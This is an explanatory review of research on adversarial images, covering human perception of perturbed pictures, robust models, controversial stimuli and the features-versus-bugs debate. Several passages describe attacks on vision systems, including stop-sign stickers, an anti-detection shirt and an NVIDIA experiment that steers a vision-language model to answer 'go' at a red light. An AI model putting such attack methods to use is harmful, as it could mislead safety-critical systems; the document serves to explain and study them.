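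The preference in Experiment 5 is surprisingly strong, given that the two types differed by only one percentage point in the earlier task. Stronger edges may make a perturbation look more like an object of any kind, which could explain the difference. In Experiment 4, both perturbations in a pair came from the same type of network, so this advantage would largely cancel out. In Experiment 5, it would favour the self-attention image in every pair. Experiment 5 is therefore good evidence that people respond to the structure of a perturbation, but weaker evidence that self-attention networks represent cats more as people do.

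### Larger effects from robust models

All the perturbations described so far came from ensembles of networks trained mainly on ordinary photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made perturbations with robust models and found a far greater effect on people. They recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. Participants chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

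This study limited the L2 distance, not the largest change in any pixel value. The main tests allowed a distance of 30 for pictures with 150,528 values between 0 and 1. That is a root mean square change of about 20 levels out of 255, and individual values could change by much more. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of this size leave people's recognition of objects intact. For comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130.

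At this size, perturbations made with a robust model led people to give answers that did not match the original photograph's category about 90% of the time. When the program aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random choice among nine. Both figures are corrected for random answers, which the researchers estimated from trials with simple shapes. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same distance, did not work either.

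The photographs, the task and the permitted distance were the same for both kinds of network, so the size of the change cannot explain the contrast. Robust training probably does. An ordinary network's answer can depend on fine patterns that mean nothing to people, and a program can change the answer by altering only those patterns. A robust model depends on fewer of them, so the program has to alter features that people also use. The images that influenced people most came from a robust model trained against perturbations with a root mean square of about 2 levels. Images from a model trained against weaker perturbations influenced people less.

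People were still harder to influence than the models. Changes to the images had to be roughly twice as large in L2 distance to alter people's answers as often as they altered those of a second robust model, trained separately in the same way.

Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. But if the program has in effect drawn a cat over a dog, "cat" may be the correct answer.

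Other results from Gaziv and colleagues suggest that in many cases the program had drawn a recognisable animal, rather than making people misperceive the original one. When it began with random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures were unconvincing for some of the animals. The noise contained no animal to misperceive, so the permitted changes were evidently large enough to draw one. The effect on photographs also stayed about the same when the viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas mistakes caused by haste should become less common as people get more time.

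Less than a second is still a short time to look at a picture, and the study did not ask people to name the pictures without a time limit. An untimed test would show how many images had kept their original category in the sense that Elsayed and colleagues required. Without it, the 90% is better understood as the share of answers in which the apparent category had changed than as a human error rate. Either way, the result supports Sharif and colleagues' finding that limiting L2 distance does not by itself preserve what people see.

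Participants also had to choose a single category, so they could not report that a picture contained parts of two animals. Gaziv and colleagues could make such pictures deliberately by aiming the program at two categories at once, and people's answers then often split between the two categories.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have examined how far robust models resemble human vision. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes perturbations that a network model of a brain region predicts will raise or lower that region's response. Perturbations made with ordinary networks looked like noise, while those made with robust networks changed the picture in ways people can interpret. For a region that responds to faces, they made the picture look more or less like a face. These images were candidates for later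 experiments on people, so they show the models' predictions and not yet the brain's actual responses.

Evidence from monkeys is mixed. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) is part of a line of work in which images designed with robust networks altered activity in the visual cortex. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine robust models with recordings from the visual cortex and found them slightly less similar to the recordings than ordinary networks were. The average correlation was 0.27 between the robust models and the brain, and 0.69 among models with similar robust training. Robust models may therefore predict the effect of certain changes to a picture without matching the brain's responses to pictures in general.

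In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust models labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit. Each of the four models in the study matched people's choices on only 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time.

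The average score over the four models had to be 50%, because every answer agreed with one of the two models being compared and contradicted the other. The informative result is that no single model scored far above 50%, which was possible if the others scored lower. People also largely agreed with one another, so each time two of these robust models disagreed, one of them had given a label that most people rejected.

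Results from models that had no part in making the pictures are easier to interpret. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models and found that they agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. Models that were more robust did not agree with people more often.

The study used newly generated pictures, not photographs with small perturbations, so it limits what Gaziv and colleagues' result implies without contradicting it. Robust training deals with small changes to the training photographs. It can make a model useful for finding changes that influence people, but it does not directly teach the model how to label pictures that differ more from those photographs, and people and models often disagree about such pictures.

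Networks can also help find pictures that people disagree about. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that one classifier rated about equally likely to be either of two numbers, or that two classifiers labelled differently. They analysed about 117,000 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits, although in many cases almost everyone chose the same one.

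Wei and colleagues then adjusted models to the past answers of 18 individuals and used them to design digits that one member of a pair should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 5. Compared with the first set of digits, the share of pictures on which the two people split between the intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points. Among those splits, the share in which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 points. The models had therefore learned something about how individuals read ambiguous digits, although the control they gave was modest. These generated digits have no original photograph to supply a correct label, so when one person reads a 3 and the other a 5, neither has clearly made a mistake.

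## Whether people and machines choose the same label

People who still see a daisy in an altered photograph might be able to guess that a machine labelled it a jaguar. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* by asking people to "think like a machine". They told participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes surprisingly, then showed them pictures that had produced surprising labels and asked them to guess the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone used images that other researchers had designed only to fool machines, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had adapted their perturbations to human eyesight.

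### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments on five sets of images. Four of the experiments used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet. In Experiment 1, participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For 45 of the 48 patterns, most people preferred AlexNet's label.

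A crude resemblance could be enough for people to choose the machine's label over a random one. If the pattern is an orange-yellow blob and the labels are "bagel" and "pinwheel", the colour alone favours "bagel". Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, people chose from all 48 labels. Experiment 3b used the same labels but asked only "What is this?", with no mention of guessing a machine's answer.

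The other four experiments each used a different set of images. Participants in Experiment 4 saw eight fooling images that resemble television static and picked the one that best fitted a label such as "robin". Experiment 5 used altered handwritten digits, and participants guessed which digit, other than the original, the machine had chosen as its label. Experiment 6 used photographs with a perturbation in one corner. Experiment 7 showed computer-drawn objects from three angles, such as an orange whose altered texture made Inception v3 label it "power drill".

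Zhou and Firestone reported the average rate of agreement only for Experiment 1. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated it for the other experiments from the same data.

| Experiment | Participants' choice | Guessing | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlexNet's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
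| 2 | AlexNet's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| 3a | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 3b | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | Eight static images for one label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| 5 | Nine digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| 6 | Machine's label or a random one, altered corner | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 7 | Machine's label or a random one, altered object | 50% | 60% | 83% |

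*Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render (2019)*, a commentary on a personal blog, objected that people who can work out what misled a machine do not necessarily process images as it does. Experiment 3b partly answers this for the patterns, because people chose AlexNet's label just as often when naming the picture themselves. The objection is stronger for the digits. Participants in Experiment 5 were not allowed to choose the original digit, so the result shows that they had some idea which other digit the marks suggested, but not whether they would ever misread the original.

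Zhou and Firestone also found that agreement in Experiment 4 rose over the eight trials, and suggested that people might learn to decipher such images with practice. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people may also have improved by ruling out images they had already matched.

They doubted that the method would extend to the panda, writing that people probably could not see a gibbon in it even in a forced choice. They considered perturbations of this kind less relevant to real cameras, because a small rotation or change of size is usually enough to restore the original label. They also argued that people may miss such changes because their eyes have limited sharpness and contrast sensitivity, which would reveal little about how the brain recognises objects. Veerabadran and colleagues later measured a bias at 2 levels, but it was slight and falls far short of seeing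 a gibbon.

### Counting people and counting answers

The last column of the table gives the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In Experiment 1 the share was 98%, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". This measure counts a person who agreed on 25 of the 48 patterns the same as one who agreed on all 48. If everyone had only a 60% chance of agreeing on each pattern, about nine in ten people would still score above half. The 98% therefore shows that the tendency to agree was widespread, but it is a poor measure of how strong it was.

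In Experiments 3a and 3b the threshold was lower still. Guessing gives an average of one match in 48, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. The reported 88% and 90% should therefore be compared with 45%. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments matched AlexNet on half of the patterns.

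Agreement also varied greatly between patterns. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and many people chose that label. The "computer keyboard" pattern has rows of repeated rectangles, which fit a keyboard but also other things. For 21 of the 48 patterns, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance. On average, AlexNet's label was people's ninth or tenth most frequent choice among the 48 labels. In Experiment 3a it was their most frequent choice for only a quarter of the patterns.

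Firestone was one of the reviewers of the article by Dujmović and colleagues, and the published reviews contain a defence of the original analysis that is evidently his. Zhou and Firestone had wanted to refute the claim by Nguyen and colleagues that their fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which Nguyen and colleagues had not tested on people. The defence uses the analogy of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, that description is wrong, even if most of them lose very little. According to the review, Nguyen later accepted that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

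The defence refutes that claim, and so does the average in Experiment 1, without counting participants. But the averages are needed to show how often people and AlexNet choose the same label. With 48 labels to choose from, people disagreed with AlexNet about nine times in ten.

### Changing the images and the answers

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour and curvature. If so, people should agree with the network less often when the other labels also fit those features. In the first of five new experiments, they took ten of the 48 patterns and asked people to choose among four labels for each. One pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". The alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing curve. Across the ten patterns, people chose the network's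 label 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Another group saw the same patterns with random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

An invented example shows how a little information can produce both results. Suppose a feature of the picture lets people rule out 55% of all possible labels but does not help them choose among the other 45%, which include the machine's. With three random alternatives, people would pick the machine's label about 50% of the time. With one random alternative, as in Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 1, they would pick it about 78% of the time, close to the actual 74%. If there were three alternatives and all of them shared the feature, people would have to guess and would pick the machine's label 25% of the time. Under the same assumption, agreement with 48 labels would be about 5%. It was actually 10%, probably because a few patterns,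 such as the fence, fitted their labels unusually well.

Zhou and Firestone designed their second-choice test to rule out this kind of guessing. Dujmović and colleagues replied that a network's second choice is not necessarily the hardest alternative for people, especially when the network has more than 99% confidence in its first choice. But they chose their own alternatives by judgement. A score near 25% shows that the picture fits "lighter" or "table lamp" about as well as "volcano", not that it looks nothing like a volcano.

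In their second experiment, they kept the labels and changed the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, and 100 people picked the one that looked most like the labelled object and the one that looked least like it. New participants chose the same label as the network well above chance for the "most like" images and below chance for the "least like" ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Some difference was inevitable, since people had sorted the images by resemblance. But the result counts against the idea that a network has learned what a penguin, for example, looks like in roughly the way people have. If it had, every image it confidently labels a penguin should look somewhat like one.

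The third experiment compared images evolved for ImageNet networks with images evolved for digit networks. People chose from ten labels, so chance was 10%. They chose the network's label about 26% of the time for the ImageNet images, only slightly more often than chance for patterned digit images, and at chance for digit images that look like static. For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own static images for two ImageNet networks, changing random pixels by repeated gradient steps until the network's confidence in a label passed 99%. People had to pick which of three such images contained the labelled object. They scored at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. In Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 4, people had chosen the network's label for static images 29% of the time, when chance was 12.5%, but Zhou and Firestone noticed that many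 of those images contain a small object-like shape near the centre. Whether people can decipher a fooling image therefore depends partly on the program that made it.

The reviewers asked how well separately trained networks agree with each other on such images. If two networks disagree as much as a person and a network do, low human agreement is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines. The fifth experiment partly addresses this problem, because Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. People still chose that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared features with the picture.

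The experiment's design makes the below-chance result less surprising. The researchers had asked 20 people what each image looked like and chose the competing labels from their suggestions, so those labels reflected what people already saw in the picture. They had also removed images that plainly showed the labelled object, on which people and networks were most likely to agree. All ten networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, which may explain some of their agreement with one another. Still, the experiment shows that an image can mislead many networks in the same way while people see something else in it.

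The experiment also bears on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture. They proposed that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class when the adversarial pattern is visible, works on several systems and survives changes of viewpoint, and when the systems it fools recognise ordinary images as well as people do. The results with random alternative labels fit the conjecture if "resemblance" means that the target label describes the image better than a random one. They do not support the stronger claim that the target class is what people would most naturally see. The experiment is not a complete test, because Dujmović and colleagues did not check whether their images still worked from other viewpoints.

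Dujmović and colleagues also disputed that the limits of human eyesight explain most of the difference. The same program produced some images that people could match to the label and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the second kind depended on details too fine to see. Other researchers have made networks mislabel objects by changing their colours or turning them to unusual angles, which anyone can see. These cases do not apply to the panda, for which eyesight remains a plausible explanation.

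Zhou and Firestone can still argue that many fooling images contain features people can connect with the machine's label, and that human intuition predicts machine errors better than earlier authors had assumed. Dujmović and colleagues can argue that people's ability to predict the machine's label is modest, varies from image to image, and can disappear when the alternative labels are well chosen. They also conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways, but this is harder to establish from images selected because they fool networks.

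### Looking like a thing and looking to be that thing

A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone used this distinction to explain why a classifier's answer to a fooling image seems so strange. People can say either that a picture resembles an object or that it shows one, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to answer "bagel" both for a photograph of a bagel and for a blob that resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list.

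Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, developed this into a general argument. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it shows in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Firestone argued that a classifier's odd answers may likewise come partly from the limits of its task. One of the fooling images consists of black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, and AlexNet labels it "crossword puzzle". A person could say that it only looks like a crossword puzzle, but AlexNet has to choose from a fixed list of labels. In Firestone's view, its high confidence means roughly that "crossword puzzle" is the best label on the list, and a person who had to use the same list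 might be just as confident of that.

This explains well why a classifier names an object at all, but less well why it names that particular object. People who used the same 48 labels ranked AlexNet's label ninth or tenth on average. They also spread their answers over several labels with similar features, while the network gave one of its 1,000 labels more than 99% confidence. The 99% is weaker evidence of a difference than the ranking, because softmax can turn a moderate lead in score into near-certainty. Letting a network reject every label does not solve the problem by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network could reject all ten digits but still usually accepted random noise.

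Firestone accepted that a fair comparison can also confirm a difference. His example was a 2018 study in which networks had to decide whether two simple shapes were the same. People and networks had the same two answers available, so a limited list of answers could not explain any gap. People needed about six examples to learn one of these problems, while the best network still could not do significantly better than chance after a million.

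### Images that divide two models

Both sides in the dispute used images that researchers had made to fool one network, and their results depended on which images and answers they picked. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed using controversial stimuli instead, which are images to which two models give clearly different labels. Both labels cannot be right, so people's answers will count against at least one of the models. Researchers using this method do not need to assume a correct label in advance, as they do when they treat a slightly perturbed image of a panda as still showing a panda.

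To make such an image, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a score. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the score is

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on. If A gives 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, while B gives 80% to 3 and 10% to 7, the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. The minimum makes the score high only when both models are confident and each rejects the other's answer. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

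Golan and colleagues applied the method to nine digit classifiers and showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. Participants rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, from 0 to 100%. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so participants could report two digits or none. The models also scored each digit separately, which removed the restriction that Firestone had pointed out. Many models, including one whose training had included pictures without digits, still confidently detected digits in images that looked meaningless to people.

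The model whose scores best matched people's ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, whereas most of the others had learned only to tell the digits apart. With small colour photographs, a model that combined both kinds of learning matched best, followed by robust models. But no model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

The ranking changed when Golan and colleagues looked only at ordinary images instead of those designed to cause disagreement. The digit model that had ranked first did worse than models trained only to tell digits apart, and the best match for photographs was a network first trained on ImageNet. They wrote that natural images will always be a necessary benchmark but are insufficient because models trained on similar images mostly agree about them.

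### Four robust models and 1,008 pictures

When this method searched for images on which two robust models disagreed, it often produced images that people could not recognise as anything. These images reveal a difference, but they do not show where people and models draw the line between, say, a lion and a race car. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched among the outputs of an image generator, which kept the pictures looking like objects. They used four robust models, each trained for a perturbation limit of 4 levels, and eight labels. For each pair of models and each pair of labels, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement. For each picture, ten of the 60 participants chose one of the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

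| Predictor of a participant's answer | Pictures and answers included | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Pictures made to target that model | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four models | Same pictures, "certain" answers only | 48.0–52.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Same pictures, "certain" answers only | 92.6–93.5% |
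| Each of the four models | Pictures made with two other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models, on average | All pictures | 67.3% |
| One other participant, on average | All pictures | 81.3% |

Ambiguous pictures cannot explain the results near 50%. When people were certain, they agreed with one another even more, but the models matched them no better. On pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the models matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also used a measure that takes account of how strongly a model favoured its label and how sure the person was. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The two convolutional models scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but reliably above 0, while the scores of the two self-attention models could not be distinguished from 0.

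The four models had to average 50%, but a single model could have scored far higher. If one of them drew its boundaries between categories where the average person does, the search could still find pictures on which it disagreed with another model, but people would usually choose its label. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial answers from one model's preferences, with enough random variation that the simulated people agreed with one another about as much as the real ones. That model then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures designed to target it, depending on which of the four they used, so the other three would have to average about 38%. In the real data, no model matched more than 57.9% of people's answers when compared with any other model.

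The scores near 50% do not measure how often these models go wrong in general, because the search looks for disagreement and even a rare kind of mistake can fill the whole set of pictures. The same four models did much better on pictures made with two other models, which suggests that many of the failures were specific to the targeted model. Nobody designed pictures to exploit an individual participant's weaknesses, so people had an easier test than the targeted models.

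The 17 further models, which were not used to make the pictures, matched individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants matched one another (95% interval 12 to 16 points). But two robust models disagreed on these pictures, which may also be difficult for other robust models.

The study also cannot show how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs. All its pictures came from a generator, and people had to choose one of two labels even if a picture looked like neither. When the four models chose from 1,000 labels for a sample of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, they were correct between 71% and 80% of the time.

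## Common explanations and where each misleads

Popular accounts tend to explain adversarial images in one of five ways: the change is invisible noise, the picture is an optical illusion for machines, the machine sees only numbers, someone has hacked the machine, or the mistake proves that the machine understands nothing. All five are partly right, but each can lead readers to a conclusion that experiments contradict. No agreed explanation can replace them yet, because researchers have proposed several causes and still disagree about how much each explains.

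### "Invisible noise"

NVIDIA's post for software developers, *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, traces the subject to the discovery that "human-imperceptible pixel perturbations" can control a classifier's answers. Researchers use similar words. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls the perturbations "imperceptible by humans", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* says an adversarial example and its original look identical to the human eye.

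This is accurate for some perturbations. In Redgrave and Czajka's test, people almost always missed a change of one level. But a reader will assume that somebody checked the pictures being described, and Szegedy and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's example, the ostrich figure of 2013, on a panel of viewers. The word "noise" also wrongly suggests that any random disturbance would work.

In press coverage, a cautious claim can become an absolute one within a few paragraphs. *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar*, an article in the Swiss computer magazine PCtipp, covers RisingAttacK, an attack from 2025. The attack identifies which features of a picture matter most for the attacker's goal and how sensitive the network is to changes in them, then alters them slightly. The article first says that viewers will barely notice the changes, or not notice them at all, then quotes Wu, one of the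 researchers, as saying that the altered image looks exactly like the original to people. It gives no perturbation size and describes no test with viewers, so readers cannot judge either claim.

### Attacks that anyone can see

Attackers who alter a physical object often do not try to hide the change. In the best-known case, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign in 2018. The stickers are plainly visible, and one version resembles graffiti. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, an essay on what adversarial images mean for science, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) writes that automated vehicles "blow through" such signs. That goes beyond the experiment, because Eykholt and colleagues ran sign classifiers on photographs and video of the altered signs and did not test whether a car would brake.

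Also in 2018, Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle from most of the angles they photographed. The pattern is visible, but the object still looks like a turtle. Buckner describes a third case, in which a 40-year-old man wore glasses with a printed pattern and face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

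An attack that succeeds on a computer may not work as a physical sticker, as an NVIDIA experiment shows. It gave PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model, a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" A program with full access to the model repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the logit of "go" and lower the logit of "stop". After four rounds, the logit of "stop" was still 1.3 higher. After twenty, the logit of "go" was 8.1 higher, making "go" about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The same method also made the model answer "eject", which the designers of a traffic system might never have considered. NVIDIA then confined the changes to a white square to imitate a sticker, but warned that such patches are unlikely to work in the physical world because their placement would have to be accurate to the pixel.

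In 2026 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented a shirt with a loud pattern of colours and overlapping shapes, which he had found by trial and error with the help of an AI program. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, he tested the shirt with another program, YOLO, which is freely available and finds objects in pictures. The article gives no detection rates and names no surveillance camera on which the shirt worked, so the headline goes beyond what he tested. The headline also misdescribes the failure, because a detector that misses a person reports no person there rather than classifying the person as something other than human. Weckert's explanation is that the colours provoke strong responses in the network's early layers and the shapes break up the outline of the body. This is plausible, but the article describes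 no experiment that tested it.

### "A hack"

Wu uses the German word "hacken" for what RisingAttacK does to AI vision systems. The word correctly suggests that someone designed the failure, but it also suggests a break-in. PCtipp reinforces this by adding that a hacker could install code on an X-ray machine to make its AI system give false diagnoses. That would be an ordinary intrusion, which an adversarial image does not require. The classifier runs its usual program, with the settings it learned in training, on a picture that someone has altered. A stronger password would not prevent the error, and there is no faulty line of code for an update to correct.

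A related explanation compares adversarial examples to software bugs. A hastily written program may pass every test and still have bugs in the parts the tests did not cover. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the objection that different hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, but an adversarial example made for one network often misleads others, which may even give it the same wrong label.

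### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks misclassify the same adversarial images because they learn the same patterns from photographs. These patterns help to predict labels, but people do not use them, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

Their definition of a feature is broad: any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

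E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not after an attacker has altered them. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in favour of the right label, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average then becomes −0.2, which favours the wrong label. Ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so a network learns to use both robust and non-robust features.

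Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on photographs with labels that looked wrong. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, then altered the picture in 100 small steps to make an ordinary network, already trained on CIFAR-10, give it that label. They limited the L2 distance, which allowed a root mean square change of about 2.3 levels. The network might now label a photograph of a dog "cat", while a person would still see a dog. They replaced the photograph's correct label with "cat". They then trained a new network on these relabelled pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

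When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original photographs. In a harder version, they moved every label to the next one on the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call an ordinary dog a frog, but the new network labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. It had never seen a dog labelled "dog", so it must have learned to recognise dogs from the perturbations that the researchers had added to pictures of other things. Those perturbations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of dogs.

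In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training pictures that mainly contained the features a robust model uses, then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. Under attacks with the same L2 limit, this network still answered correctly 21.9% of the time, compared with 0% for a network trained on the original photographs and 70.9% for a robust model. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the training method.

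### Objections to the features account

The perturbations might also contain faint traces of features people use, such as a cat's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy he examined in the random-label version. Such traces are less likely to explain the harder version, because the visible animal in each picture consistently points to the wrong label and is much stronger than any trace.

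Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not contain usable patterns of this kind. He changed the standard method so that each step pushed the attacked network towards the wrong label and ten similar networks towards the right one. With a limit of 8 levels, the resulting images misled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network chose the same wrong label for only 0.8% of them. For images made by the standard method, that figure was 52.1%. When Nakkiran used his images in the harder relabelling experiment, the new network classified only 2.5% of test photographs correctly. It gave 75.9% the shifted label because it had learned from the visible objects instead.

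Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives the share of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs that each new network classified correctly.

| Relabelled pictures used for training | Random new label | Next label on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Standard attack, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
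| Standard attack, Nakkiran | not tested | 23.7% |
| Attack designed not to transfer, Nakkiran | not tested | 2.5% |
| Attack designed not to transfer, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Nakkiran also built a task in which the pictures contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell almost black squares from almost white ones. The pixels vary slightly at random, and 10% of the training pictures have the wrong label. A simple classifier could solve the task perfectly and withstand changes of about 115 levels. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network until it reproduced nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, a change of about 1.3 levels could reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when he stopped training early. Overfitting, which means learning the chance details of a particular training set, can therefore cause the problem without non-robust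 features.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their explanation of transfer, because the images didn't transfer and contained no patterns a new network could learn from. Both points are fair, though the title of their paper suggests that all adversarial examples are features.

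In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether the patterns should be called features. They tested them with training methods that do not rely on labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns that had worked well for networks trained on labels were of little use to these methods. Li and colleagues concluded that the patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training.

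### "Only numbers" and "an optical illusion"

Weckert argues that AI systems never learned what a human is, and that "they learned what humans statistically look like in millions of training images". The more common version is that a machine sees only numbers. Both statements describe the input and the training reasonably well, but they can mislead a listener into concluding that the numbers have no real connection with the objects in the picture and that the machine's answers are therefore arbitrary. The relabelling experiments count against this, because patterns taken from perturbations helped a new network recognise real animals. The use of numbers also cannot explain the failure by itself, because a robust model receives the same pixel values and resists many changes that defeat an ordinary network. The difference lies in how each network processes them.

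OpenAI's public explanation, which uses the panda, compares adversarial examples to optical illusions for machines. In both cases, a carefully designed picture produces a predictable mistake in a system that usually works well. But the comparison suggests that people are unaffected by adversarial examples. In fact, perturbations made for networks slightly bias human choices too. And since most people fall for the same illusions, readers may expect all machines to fall for the same adversarial images. But Nakkiran's images misled one network and almost never had the same effect on another with the same design and training data.

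### "It understands nothing"

When Goodfellow and colleagues described the panda, they also compared the classifiers of the time to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". A Potemkin village is a row of false fronts with nothing behind them. The comparison is a useful warning that high accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show how a network arrives at its answers. It would be misleading if taken to mean that the network has learned nothing about the world, because the non-robust patterns also predict the labels of photographs the network has never seen. Whether using those patterns counts as understanding is a separate question, which none of these experiments tests. People also make more mistakes when they briefly see pictures perturbed for networks, so such mistakes alone do not show that a viewer lacks knowledge of the objects pictured.

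Buckner argues that the debate has overlooked a possibility between a real property of the object and random noise. The patterns might be artefacts, produced by the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably shows where the light source is, but its shape and colours depend on the lens as well as the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him the visual disturbance that comes with a migraine. During his time there, the disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

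A network's non-robust patterns could help it predict labels, and be found by other networks that process pictures in the same way, without being properties of dogs or cats. If so, the explanation "it found a real pattern that people cannot see" would be as misleading as "it understands nothing".

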